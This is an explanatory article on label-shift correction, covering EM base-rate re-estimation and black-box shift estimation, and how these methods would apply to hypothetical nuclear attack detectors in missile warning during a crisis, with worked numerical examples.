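# Label-shift correction for nuclear attack detectors in a crisis

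## What does an attack detector's probability mean, and why does a crisis make it wrong?

Label-shift correction is a family of statistical methods for adjusting a classifier after the things it classifies have become more or less common. For example, a classifier that gives the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray learns from its training data what sick and healthy chests look like and what share of patients are sick. If an epidemic multiplies that share, the classifier's probabilities will be too low, even though pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. Label-shift methods estimate the new share from recent X-rays that no doctor has read yet, and then correct the probabilities.

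The same problem would arise for a detector that turned missile-warning data into a probability of nuclear attack. Its builders would have to train it in peacetime, but its users would need it most in a crisis, when the peacetime rate of attack no longer applies. Correction works only if attacks and non-attacks still produce the same kinds of sensor data as they did in training, and it needs a good number of new events to estimate the new rate. Both conditions may fail when an adversary chooses what to launch and when.

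### Sensors and the warning chain

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat from a ballistic missile's engines within seconds of launch and track the missile until the engines burn out. Forward radars track it independently once it comes over the horizon. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, described this sequence for the United States and put the flight time to target at eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command, assesses the satellite and radar data alongside current intelligence and passes its judgement up the chain. The president then has minutes to decide.

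Much of what the public knows about the procedure comes from SI 534-16, an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011 and released with redactions under the Freedom of Information Act in 2018. Hayes (2026) reviewed its 111 pages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and cautioned that a newer instruction may have replaced it. Part of the equipment list is out of date, because the 2011 system used Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design, and the Space Force has since retired the last two, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The overall framework lasted longer. A directive from Space Operations Command (2022) still placed warning units within Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, the system that the instruction describes.

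The instruction gives crews three jobs. In detection, they distinguish a missile launch or nuclear detonation from known satellites and from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. In discrimination, they use features such as location and heading to judge whether the event threatens US interests. In notification, they send the result to the command centres. Strategic Command accepted that each job produces anomalous reports at some rate, and that crews can adjust this rate (the rules for releasing a report can loosen in a crisis) but can never bring it to zero.

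The main safeguard against a false warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirmation by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and radars. In what the instruction calls stereo coverage, two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. This locates a missile better, but a source of error peculiar to infrared could affect both satellites at once, whereas it is unlikely to affect a radar.

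Radar confirmation shows that an object is really in flight, but not that it is part of a nuclear attack, because satellite launchers, test missiles and conventionally armed missiles also have real plumes and trajectories.

### Machine learning in missile warning

Most of the documented American work is on the detection step. Northrop Grumman has developed software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the constellation that succeeded the Defense Support Program. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there were about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, and that the software would remove four fifths of them. A company director told C4ISRNET that the software compares each track with profiles of speed, shape and altitude, and that an operator makes the final decision.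 Sodders (2023), writing for the Space Force's Space Systems Command, put the funding at $3 million and expected operational acceptance in 2025. These accounts all predate the planned delivery, so they show that the project was funded and what the manufacturer claimed, but not whether crews now use the software.

A newer ground system called FORGE is in use. Space Operations Command reported that the squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted its mission data processing for missile warning in September 2025. SciTec, the contractor, has said it applies AI and machine learning to the incoming data, without specifying which judgements depend on them.

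The closest public example of a detector that outputs a probability is still a request for proposals. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that fuses video, satellite, radar and intelligence data and issues "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The alerts could go to an analyst or feed an automated workflow. The published description doesn't cover how a supplier should choose the base rate behind the score. In research, *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* presents a probabilistic classifier for infrared satellite data, along with a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a new track with historical ones.

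Chinese researchers have published on a more ambitious version. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom, reviews papers from 2017 and 2018 in which researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. A later study from the Korla missile test complex used the same approach to try to make recognition faster and more automatic. Richter and Tom worry that a combined output makes it harder to trace a warning back to separate kinds of sensor, as dual phenomenology requires, and that an operator short of time may accept that output in place of two independent confirmations. They also concede that the Chinese system is too secret to allow much confidence either way. A fielded system can differ from what engineers study in published papers.

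No public source shows any state re-estimating the base rate of nuclear attack and correcting a warning detector for it. Claims about how such a correction would behave are therefore inferences from the statistics and from what is on record about warning systems.

### What the number means

An attack detector receives the sensor data x from one event and returns the probability that the event is a nuclear attack. That probability depends on how often events are attacks and on how much more likely x is if the event is an attack than if it is not.

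The posterior is the probability that an event is an attack given its sensor data, and it combines a fact about the world with a fact about the data. The fact about the world is the attack base rate, or prior, which is the share of sensor events that are nuclear attacks, before considering the data from the current event. The fact about the data is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable these data are under attack than under non-attack. It comes from comparing two class-conditional signatures, p(x|attack) and p(x|non-attack). Each signature is the whole distribution of sensor data within its class, including how bright the plumes are, how long they burn, where they start, and how many appear together.

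Bayes' rule does the combining, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of attack are the probability of attack divided by the probability of non-attack, so that one chance in a hundred is odds of 1 to 99. Then

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

or, written out,

P(attack|x) / P(non-attack|x) = ( p(x|attack) / p(x|non-attack) ) × ( P(attack) / P(non-attack) ).

People in warning centres have reasoned this way without the formula. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a satellite warning of incoming American missiles that his system rated as highly certain. Sankaran quotes his later explanation: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." In Bayesian terms, Petrov judged that a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles, so the likelihood ratio was low whatever confidence the system reported. He also said that he did not want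 to be the one who started a third world war, so this reasoning was not his only motive. When NORAD weighs sensor data against current intelligence, it is in effect adjusting the prior informally.

Suppose a detector is trained on data in which half the events are attacks, and in use it returns 0.99 for some event. Assume it is well calibrated on its training data, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies there, so 99% of training events that score 0.99 are attacks. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1 and the output odds are 99 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 99. Given that ratio, the posterior probability of an attack depends only on the base rate where the detector is used.

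| Attack base rate | Prior odds | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| one in two (training data) | 1 to 1 | 0.99 |
| one in a hundred | 1 to 99 | 0.5 |
| one in a thousand | 1 to 999 | 0.09 |
| one in a million | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001 |

Counting events helps explain the last row. Suppose that 99% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks produce the pattern. A million events that include a single attack will then include about 10,000 non-attacks with the pattern, so the chance that an event with the pattern is the attack is only about 1 in 10,000.

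A training set that is half attacks follows common practice. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) points out that developers of image-recognition systems commonly train on balanced classes, although real classes are rarely balanced. If only one training event in a million were an attack, the model would have almost no examples of attacks to learn from, and it could reach 99.9999% accuracy by always predicting "no attack".

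When the true base rate is known, the repair is a single multiplication:

corrected odds = output odds × ( new prior odds / training prior odds ).

Dual phenomenology adds a second kind of sensor, whose likelihood ratio multiplies the first. If an infrared satellite and a radar each contribute a likelihood ratio of 99, the combined ratio is 9,801, which gives a posterior of about 0.01 for a prior of one in a million and 0.91 for a prior of one in a thousand. That holds only if the two readings are independent within each class. They may well be independent for noise, but not for a satellite launcher, because a real rocket that has set off the infrared sensor will very probably show up on the radar too. The second reading then adds much less than a factor of 99. An extreme case comes from a Chinese commentator, cited by Richter and Tom, who argued that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk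 cruise missile from a nuclear one once it is in the air. If he is right, the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

### What a crisis changes

Suppose the builders have corrected their detector for a peacetime base rate of one in a million. The event from the table now scores 0.0001. If a crisis raises the true rate to one in a hundred, the correct probability for the same sensor data is 0.5, so the detector understates the danger by a factor of about 5,000. A detector left at its balanced training rate would overstate the danger, at 0.99, because its base rate doesn't match the crisis either.

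A crisis can lower the base rate even if it makes a nuclear attack more likely, because the base rate is the share of events that are attacks, and non-attacks also multiply in a crisis. Hayes contrasts the six to 20 missiles of an uneventful shift at Buckley with the hundreds that belligerents may fire in a day of war. If the chance of a nuclear attack tomorrow rises tenfold while conventional launches rise twentyfold, the share of launches that are nuclear attacks falls by half. A national leader would be right to be more frightened, even though any single launch would be less likely to be the start of a nuclear attack.

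The share also depends on what counts as an event. By Reim's figure, about one raw SBIRS track in 1,200 is a real launch of any kind. If Northrop's filter removes 80% of the false tracks and no real ones, a detector placed after the filter receives one launch in about 240 tracks. Every base rate after the filter is then about five times higher, even though launches are no more frequent, so a base rate measured at one point in the warning chain can't be used at another without adjustment.

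### Label shift and covariate shift

Lipton and colleagues introduce the statistical problem with an example from a clinic. Developers train a pneumonia predictor in August, on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease, and for some months it flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. Since the predictor has not changed, the patient population must have. The true rate is probably higher than 5%, because a predictor with an outdated prior will underestimate the probability of pneumonia in doubtful cases.

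To get from the flags to the true rate, one has to assume that something stayed the same between August and January. Without any such assumption, Lipton and colleagues note, the task is impossible. Write p for the source data, the labelled data on which the developers built the classifier, and q for the target data, the unlabelled cases that it meets in use. Label shift is a change in which the base rates move and the class-conditional signatures stay put:

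q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y).

More people have pneumonia, but a chest with pneumonia looks as it always did. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of measurements changes while the probability of each class given the measurements stays put:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x).

In an ordinary month, few people who cough have pneumonia. Many more do during a pneumonia epidemic, so p(pneumonia|cough) rises. A covariate-shift method would miss this rise because it assumes that p(pneumonia|cough) stays fixed.

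Whether it is more reasonable to assume label shift or covariate shift depends largely on the direction of cause and effect. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Schölkopf and others, observe that label shift suits problems in which the class causes the measurements, as diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift suits problems in which the measurements cause the class. For example, a model that predicts lung disease from smoking habits may still work in a town with more smokers, because the risk to a given smoker can be the same in both places.

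Missile warning looks like diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. A launch causes a plume, which causes a reading in an infrared sensor. A breakdown in diplomacy changes how likely somebody is to launch, but not how hot a given booster burns. The covariate-shift assumption would oddly imply that a given plume from a given place is as likely to mean attack in a calm year as on the eve of war, and that NORAD has no reason to consult intelligence.

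One weakness in the analogy is that "attack" covers many subtypes, such as a salvo from missile silos or a submarine launch on a low trajectory, each with its own signature. If a crisis changes which subtype an adversary would choose, p(x|attack) changes too, even though each booster burns as before.

### Where the attack examples come from

Label shift is a difference between target data and source data, and the source data for a nuclear attack detector contain no labelled recordings of a real attack, because no state has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile in one. Data on non-attacks are plentiful. Space Force personnel follow thousands of potential missile incidents each month, according to C4ISRNET, and Sankaran has proposed using the record of past false alerts as training data. Northrop can train its filter on real-world data because the filter has to separate missiles from false tracks,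 not recognise a nuclear attack, and real missiles fly often enough to provide examples.

Builders of an attack detector would have to assemble the attack class from test launches and simulation. A test launch supplies a real plume and trajectory, but usually of a single missile flying towards a test area. Everything else about an attack (the number of missiles, their timing, their launch points and targets, any decoys) has to come from a model of what the adversary would do. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) expect simulation to fill this gap for machine learning in early warning, but they warn that the simulations will depend on intelligence about adversary weapons and that there may be too few real events to check the result.

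Training on simulated attacks affects both halves of Bayes' rule. The training base rate becomes an artefact of how many attacks the builders chose to simulate, but this does little harm because they know the number and can divide it out. An error in the simulated signature is harder to correct. The likelihood ratio of 99 in the invented example would then describe simulated attacks, and the ratio for real ones could be 500 or 2. Falcone and colleagues describe a system trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. A better estimate of the base rate would not fix this error, which is in the likelihood ratio and was there before any crisis began.

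## How does EM re-estimate the base rate from unlabelled events?

Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct a detector with one multiplication, but in a crisis nobody knows it. A warning centre has only a run of recent events and the detector's output for each, without labels to show which ones were attacks. The standard way to estimate a base rate from such data comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data, in this case the labels, are missing. Tasche (2017) points out in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that Peters and Coberly had already studied the same algorithm in 1976.

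### Correction for a known base rate

EM uses the correction for a known base rate over and over, so it helps to see where that correction comes from. As before, p stands for the source data and q for the target data. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the signature of a class y in the source data:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y).

The same rule holds in the target data:

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y).

Saerens and colleagues then set p(x|y) equal to q(x|y). This is the step that uses unchanged signatures, and without it nothing would connect the detector's old outputs to the new conditions. Solving for the probability that users want gives

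q(y|x) = ( p(x) / q(x) ) × ( q(y) / p(y) ) × p(y|x).

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for attack and non-attack, and the two probabilities must add up to 1, so it cancels. The correction therefore doesn't require knowing how common this exact sensor reading is in either period, which nobody knows. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's new base rate divided by its old one, then divides both results by their sum.

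The earlier event scored 0.99. With a new base rate of one in a hundred, its weights are 0.99 × 0.01/0.5 for attack and 0.01 × 0.99/0.5 for non-attack. These are equal, so the corrected probability of attack is 0.5, the same as the odds formula gave.

The correction requires a slightly weaker condition than unchanged signatures, because the odds formula uses only the likelihood ratio. Tasche proved that EM also still finds the true base rate if the likelihood ratio alone stays the same. For example, bright plumes could become more common among attacks, provided that they became more common among non-attacks by the same factor. However, it seems unlikely that an adversary's change of war plan would make bright plumes more common among satellite launchers and test missiles.

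### The EM loop

When the new base rate is unknown, EM starts from a guess, normally the training base rate, and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every event's probability, using the current guess as the new base rate.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all events, and make that average the next guess.

The loop stops when the guess no longer changes.

If the events were labelled, one could count the attacks and divide by the number of events. EM instead averages the events' attack probabilities, so an event with a probability of 0.9 counts as nine tenths of an attack. A single pass isn't enough because these probabilities depend on the base rate being estimated.

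Suppose a detector with a training base rate of 0.5 scores five events 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. In the first round, EM's guess equals the training base rate, so the correction leaves the scores unchanged, and their average, 0.27, becomes the next guess. This is still too high, because the detector's scores are based on half of all events being attacks. In the second round, EM corrects the scores for a base rate of 0.27, and their average falls to 0.19.

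| Detector's score | Corrected for 0.50 | Corrected for 0.27 | Corrected for 0.19 | Corrected for 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Average (next guess) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The guesses run 0.50, 0.27, 0.19, 0.16, 0.15 and so on, and settle at 0.13. At that point, the average of the corrected probabilities equals the base rate used to correct them. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) describes this agreement as the goal of the algorithm, and shows that it is necessary but not sufficient for calibrated probabilities. A detector can therefore pass this check and still be wrong about individual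 events.

The estimate in this example depends almost entirely on one event. When EM converges, the attack probabilities of the five events sum to 0.65, and 0.57 of that comes from the event that scored 0.9. If the detector had scored it 0.99 instead, the estimate would have settled at 0.22. Without that event, the estimate would have fallen to zero. Using the result to judge that same event is also somewhat circular, because the event supplied most of the evidence for the base rate that EM then applied to it. With thousands of events the circularity hardly matters, since no single event moves the average much.

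As Esuli and colleagues note, EM must work on a batch of events because it can't update a single case in isolation. Someone at a warning centre would therefore have to decide how far back the batch should reach. A week of events would come mostly from before the crisis, while an hour might contain almost no events.

### What EM maximises

The loop looks like a rule of thumb, but it has a precise target. For a candidate base rate b, the probability of seeing the sensor data from one event is b p(x|attack) + (1 − b) p(x|non-attack). If the events are independent, the probability of seeing the whole batch is the product over all events:

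L(b) = ∏ₖ [ b p(xₖ|attack) + (1 − b) p(xₖ|non-attack) ].

This is the likelihood of b, and EM finds the b that makes it largest. A detector doesn't output the two signatures separately, but it doesn't have to. Dividing each factor by p(xₖ|non-attack), which doesn't depend on b, and taking logarithms leaves

log L(b) = constant + Σₖ log( 1 + b (Rₖ − 1) ),

where Rₖ is the likelihood ratio of event k. The detector's score and its training base rate determine Rₖ. For the five events the ratios are 9, 0.25, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05.

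The two steps of the loop follow from treating the labels as missing. With labels, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on b would be log b for each attack and log(1 − b) for each non-attack. EM replaces each unknown label with its current probability rₖ, which gives

Σₖ [ rₖ log b + (1 − rₖ) log(1 − b) ].

The average of the rₖ is the value of b that maximises this sum, which is why the algorithm has an averaging step. As with EM in general, the true likelihood L(b) never falls from one round to the next.

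*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) gives a short proof that EM converges to the global maximum of the log-likelihood. Saerens and colleagues had warned that EM might stop at a lower local maximum, although this never happened in their simulations. Each term in the sum above is the logarithm of a linear function of b. Such a function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. The log-likelihood therefore has no lower local maxima, and since it is also bounded, EM converges to the global maximum. Other optimisers would also reach it. In the experiments reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), gradient ascent reached similar results to EM but took longer to converge.

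If the likelihood has only one peak, the starting value affects how many rounds EM needs but not its final estimate. Saerens and colleagues suggest that users who know something about the new base rate can start from that value instead of the training rate, but doing so would then only change how quickly EM finishes. In the five-event example, an analyst who started at 0.001 after a reassuring intelligence report would get 0.13, and so would a colleague who started at 0.8. The exceptions are starting values of exactly 0 and exactly 1, which EM can never move away from. To give intelligence a lasting influence, an analyst would have to add it to the likelihood as separate evidence, which the 2002 procedure doesn't do.

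### The 2002 experiments

Saerens and colleagues first tested EM on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset of 7,400 cases with 20 numerical features. Its two classes are equally common and come from normal distributions with different covariances. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, so the training base rate was 50%. They drew nine test sets of 1,000 cases, in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%, and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared EM with the older confusion-matrix method, which uses a classifier's error rates instead of its probabilities. EM never took more than five rounds.

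| True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
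| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the true base rate than the confusion-matrix method's at both ends of the range, though both methods were biased towards 50%. Saerens and colleagues attributed the bias to the network's training on balanced data. Accuracy improved most where the base rate had moved furthest, and EM achieved most of the possible gain without using the true rate.

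They also tested EM with less data, at a true base rate of 20%. Cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 raised EM's average estimate by a few points, to about 24%. Cutting the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference, so they concluded that the method doesn't depend strongly on the number of new cases. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because each figure is an average over ten runs, which hides the scatter between runs that a small test set makes worse. A warning centre would have only one batch, so its estimate would be subject to that scatter.

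Saerens and colleagues ran a more realistic test on three medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 100 networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data in which 20% of patients belonged to the rarer class.

| Dataset | EM estimate (true rate 20%) | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
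| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% |

EM's estimates were within five points of the truth, and it did worse than the confusion-matrix method only on the liver data. The accuracy gains for diabetes and liver disorders are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always chose the more common class would have scored 80% on both.

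The lowest base rate in any of these tests was 10%. In the Ringnorm set at that rate, 100 of the 1,000 cases belonged to the rarer class, and EM estimated the rate at 14.7%, which was 4.7 points too high. For an event with a likelihood ratio of 99, that error moves the posterior from 0.92 to 0.94. A warning detector might face a much lower base rate, such as one attack in a million events, or one in a hundred in a grave crisis. If the true rate were 1% and the estimate were again 4.7 points too high, the posterior for the same event would move from 0.5 to 0.86. The 2002 results don't show whether the error would shrink along with the base rate, because Saerens and colleagues didn't test rates that low.

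### Testing whether the base rate has moved

When the base rate had not moved, correcting for it did slight damage: at a true rate of 50%, accuracy on Ringnorm fell from 87.0% to 86.9%. The cause is ordinary sampling noise, since EM will nearly always return something a little different from the old rate. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a likelihood-ratio test before any correction. (This ratio compares two base rates for a whole batch. It isn't the likelihood ratio of a single event.)

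The test compares the likelihood of the batch at EM's estimate with its likelihood at the old base rate. EM maximises the likelihood, so the first is always at least as high as the second, and the test measures how large the difference is. If the base rate hasn't changed, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With two classes, this distribution has one degree of freedom, and a value above 6.6 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. On Ringnorm, the test was significant at the 1% level in all ten runs at every base rate except 50%, where it was significant in none.

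Those runs had 1,000 cases each. With the five events from the worked example, log L(b) is higher at 0.13 than at 0.5 by 0.91, so the test statistic is 1.8, too small to justify correcting the detector. Four times as many events with the same mix of scores would give 7.3, enough to reject a base rate of one in two but not one in a million, for which the statistic is only 1.9. The chi-square approximation is rough for such small batches, but the evidence really is weak. A score of 0.9 from this detector means a likelihood ratio of only 9, so a few events like that are weak evidence against a very low base rate, and the test could still favour no correction after a crisis had begun.

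The test assumes that signatures haven't changed, so a change in what non-attacks look like could produce a significant result even if the attack base rate stayed the same.

### Three assumptions

Saerens and colleagues state three assumptions behind their method. The classifier's probabilities must be reasonably close to the true ones. Whoever assembled the training set must have selected cases by class and not by their measurements, so that the signatures stay the same. And the new dataset must be large enough to estimate the base rate accurately. They argue that the first and third requirements can be relaxed somewhat, because EM still worked in their experiments with poorly trained networks and small test sets.

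They don't claim the same for the signatures, and couldn't, because they drew every test set from the same pool of cases as the training set. The assumption that signatures are the same in training and in use is doubtful for a nuclear attack detector even before a crisis starts, because its attack examples would come from simulations and test launches.

Later work found that EM depends more on calibrated probabilities than the original tests suggested. Esuli and colleagues noted that those tests were small and had only two classes, and they ran far larger ones on Reuters news stories. Compared with counting the classifier's verdicts, EM cut the error in the estimated base rate by 43.5% on average in 129,500 two-class runs when the classifier was calibrated, and raised it by 72.7% when it wasn't. EM also did worse with more classes, and with 37 it made the estimates worse even for calibrated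 classifiers. They advise using EM only when the outputs are calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large. A detector that separates attack from non-attack meets the condition on classes, but one with a separate class for every attack subtype might not.

### A variant that counts verdicts

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a recent alternative that replaces EM's averaging step with a running count. LEIP first estimates the base rates by counting the classifier's predictions on the events where the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining events one at a time, from most to least confident. For each one, it corrects the probabilities with the current estimate, adds the more probable class to the count, and updates the estimate. A final pass repeats the correction for all events,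 including the initial ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that LEIP can tolerate worse calibration than EM because it uses only which class the classifier rates most probable, whereas EM averages the probabilities themselves. They compared the methods on two standard ten-class image collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), across 50 random shifts at each level of severity. With well-calibrated classifiers, LEIP beat EM throughout. In one typical CIFAR-10 setting, the mean squared error in the estimated shift was 0.00057 for LEIP and 0.00123 for EM. But their claim that LEIP wins consistently under different kinds of calibration is too strong. On MNIST, EM was slightly better in most of the settings where the classifier was uncalibrated or had only the simplest calibration, which is surprising if LEIP needs less calibration.

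Counting whole verdicts is also a drawback when the class of interest is rare. Suppose LEIP starts from the four most confident of the five events in the worked example. One of these is an attack verdict, so the first estimate is 0.25. LEIP then counts the event that scored 0.2 as a non-attack, which makes the final estimate one in five, or 0.20, where EM gave 0.13. With five events, LEIP can't return an estimate between zero and 0.20. The same problem would arise in a large batch with a true base rate of one in a hundred. Once LEIP's running estimate was near that rate, any attack with a likelihood ratio below 99 would have a corrected probability under 0.5, so LEIP would count it as a non-attack, while EM would count it as a fraction of an attack.

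Zhang and colleagues report a related drawback of the correction, whichever method supplies the base rates. Under the most severe shifts, corrected classifiers were more accurate overall but had clearly lower average recall, which is the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes. Lowering a class's base rate makes the classifier less likely to choose that class, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. An attack detector corrected to a low base rate would also miss more attacks, unless its users lowered the probability at which it raises an alarm.

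## How does black-box shift estimation use the detector's known error rates?

EM uses a detector's probabilities, so poor calibration can make its estimate inaccurate. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses only the detector's classifications. It counts how many new events the detector flags as attacks, then corrects that count using the detector's error rates on labelled data.

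### From a flag rate to a base rate

The labelled source data supply two numbers: the hit rate s, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-flag rate f, which is the share of non-attacks that it flags. Let q, short for q(attack), be the unknown new base rate. Attacks that the detector catches make up a share s q of all new events, and non-attacks that it wrongly flags make up f (1 − q). The overall flag rate is therefore

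r = s q + f (1 − q),

and solving for q gives

q = (r − f) / (s − f).

r is easy to observe because counting flags requires no labels. The rates s and f carry over from the source data if the signatures stay the same, because the detector's output depends only on an event's sensor data. If attacks produce the same mix of sensor data as before, the detector will flag the same share of them.

Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia clinic shows the formula at work. Its predictor flagged about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. They give no error rates, so suppose that the predictor flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the rest, which fits the August figure if one patient in 1,000 was ill. For January,

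q = (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.6 − 0.0004) = 0.083.

Among 10,000 January patients, about 830 would have pneumonia. The predictor would flag about 496 of them and 4 of the others, for a total of 500 flags. If label shift held, doctors who later read all the X-rays should find roughly 830 cases, not 500. The new base rate also changes each patient's probability of pneumonia. If the predictor was calibrated in August, a January patient who scores 0.1 has a corrected probability of 0.91.

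Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this formula in 1966, which Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their 2018 paper. The formula is also the confusion-matrix method that Saerens and colleagues compared with EM. The 2018 paper added an error bound, a test for shift and experiments on images.

### Several classes at once

With more than two classes, the error rates form a table called the confusion matrix. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of source events that belong to class j and receive verdict i. For the clinic it is

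| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Not flagged | 0.0004 | 0.9986 |

BBSE looks for a weight for each class, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), which is the class's new base rate divided by its old one. If μ lists the share of new events that receive each verdict, then

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

In January μ is (0.05, 0.95), and the solution is a weight of about 83 for pneumonia and 0.92 for no pneumonia. Multiplying 83 by the old base rate of 0.1% again gives a January base rate of 8.3%. A detector that classifies attacks by subtype would need this version, with a column for each subtype, such as silo-missile salvos or submarine launches.

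### What the assumptions would mean for an attack detector

Lipton and colleagues prove that BBSE's estimate converges on the true base rates as both datasets grow, under three assumptions.

BBSE assumes that the signatures are the same in the source and target data, though the two-class formula needs only s and f to stay the same. It would therefore still work if the plumes changed in a way that didn't affect the detector's output. For an attack detector, however, s would come from simulated attacks and test launches. If the detector flags 90% of simulated attacks but only 45% of real ones, BBSE will estimate about half the true base rate when false flags are rare, and analysts won't be able to detect the error from the flag count.

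Every class in the target data must also appear in the source data. Simulated attacks formally satisfy this condition. But if the detector has a separate class for each attack subtype, an attack with a weapon that the detector's builders never simulated would violate it. If all attacks share a single class, the new weapon would instead violate the first assumption, because it changes what that class looks like.

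Finally, the confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means s and f must differ, since a detector that flags attacks and non-attacks equally often gives no information about which are more common. Builders can check this condition on labelled data before a crisis, which they can't do for the first assumption. The condition fails for any two classes that look identical to the sensors, as nuclear and conventional Tomahawks would if the Chinese commentator is right. It can also fail when a class is so rare in training that the detector never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or averaging the detector's probabilities instead of counting its predictions. Merging the two Tomahawk classes would let BBSE estimate how common Tomahawks are, but not how many of them are nuclear.

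### Why the detector can be inaccurate and uncalibrated

BBSE corrects for the detector's measured error rates, so those rates need not be small. For example, a poor detector might flag 60% of attacks and 20% of non-attacks. At a base rate of 30%, it flags 32% of events, and BBSE recovers the base rate as (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 30%. The estimate is noisier than a perfect detector's because dividing by s − f magnifies the random variation in the flag rate. With 1,000 events and exactly known error rates, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, against 1.4 for a perfect detector. The poor detector would need about six and a half times as many events to match the perfect detector's standard error.

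For a similar reason, the estimate doesn't depend on the detector being calibrated. If its scores are all too high, it flags more events of both kinds, but s and f rise too. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes BBSE as roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a coarse form of calibration. In effect, BBSE assigns one probability to all flagged events and another to all unflagged events, taking both from the confusion matrix.

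BBSE discards information because it uses only whether each event was flagged, not how high it scored. Suppose the detector from the five-event example flags any event that scores above 0.5, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. It flags one event, so BBSE estimates the base rate at 0.125, close to EM's 0.13. If the top event had scored 0.99, EM would have returned 0.22, and if it had scored 0.51, EM would have returned zero, but BBSE would still have returned 0.125 in both cases. Garg and colleagues attribute BBSE's weaker results in practice to this loss of information, and Alexandari and colleagues found that EM outperforms BBSE after a suitable calibration step.

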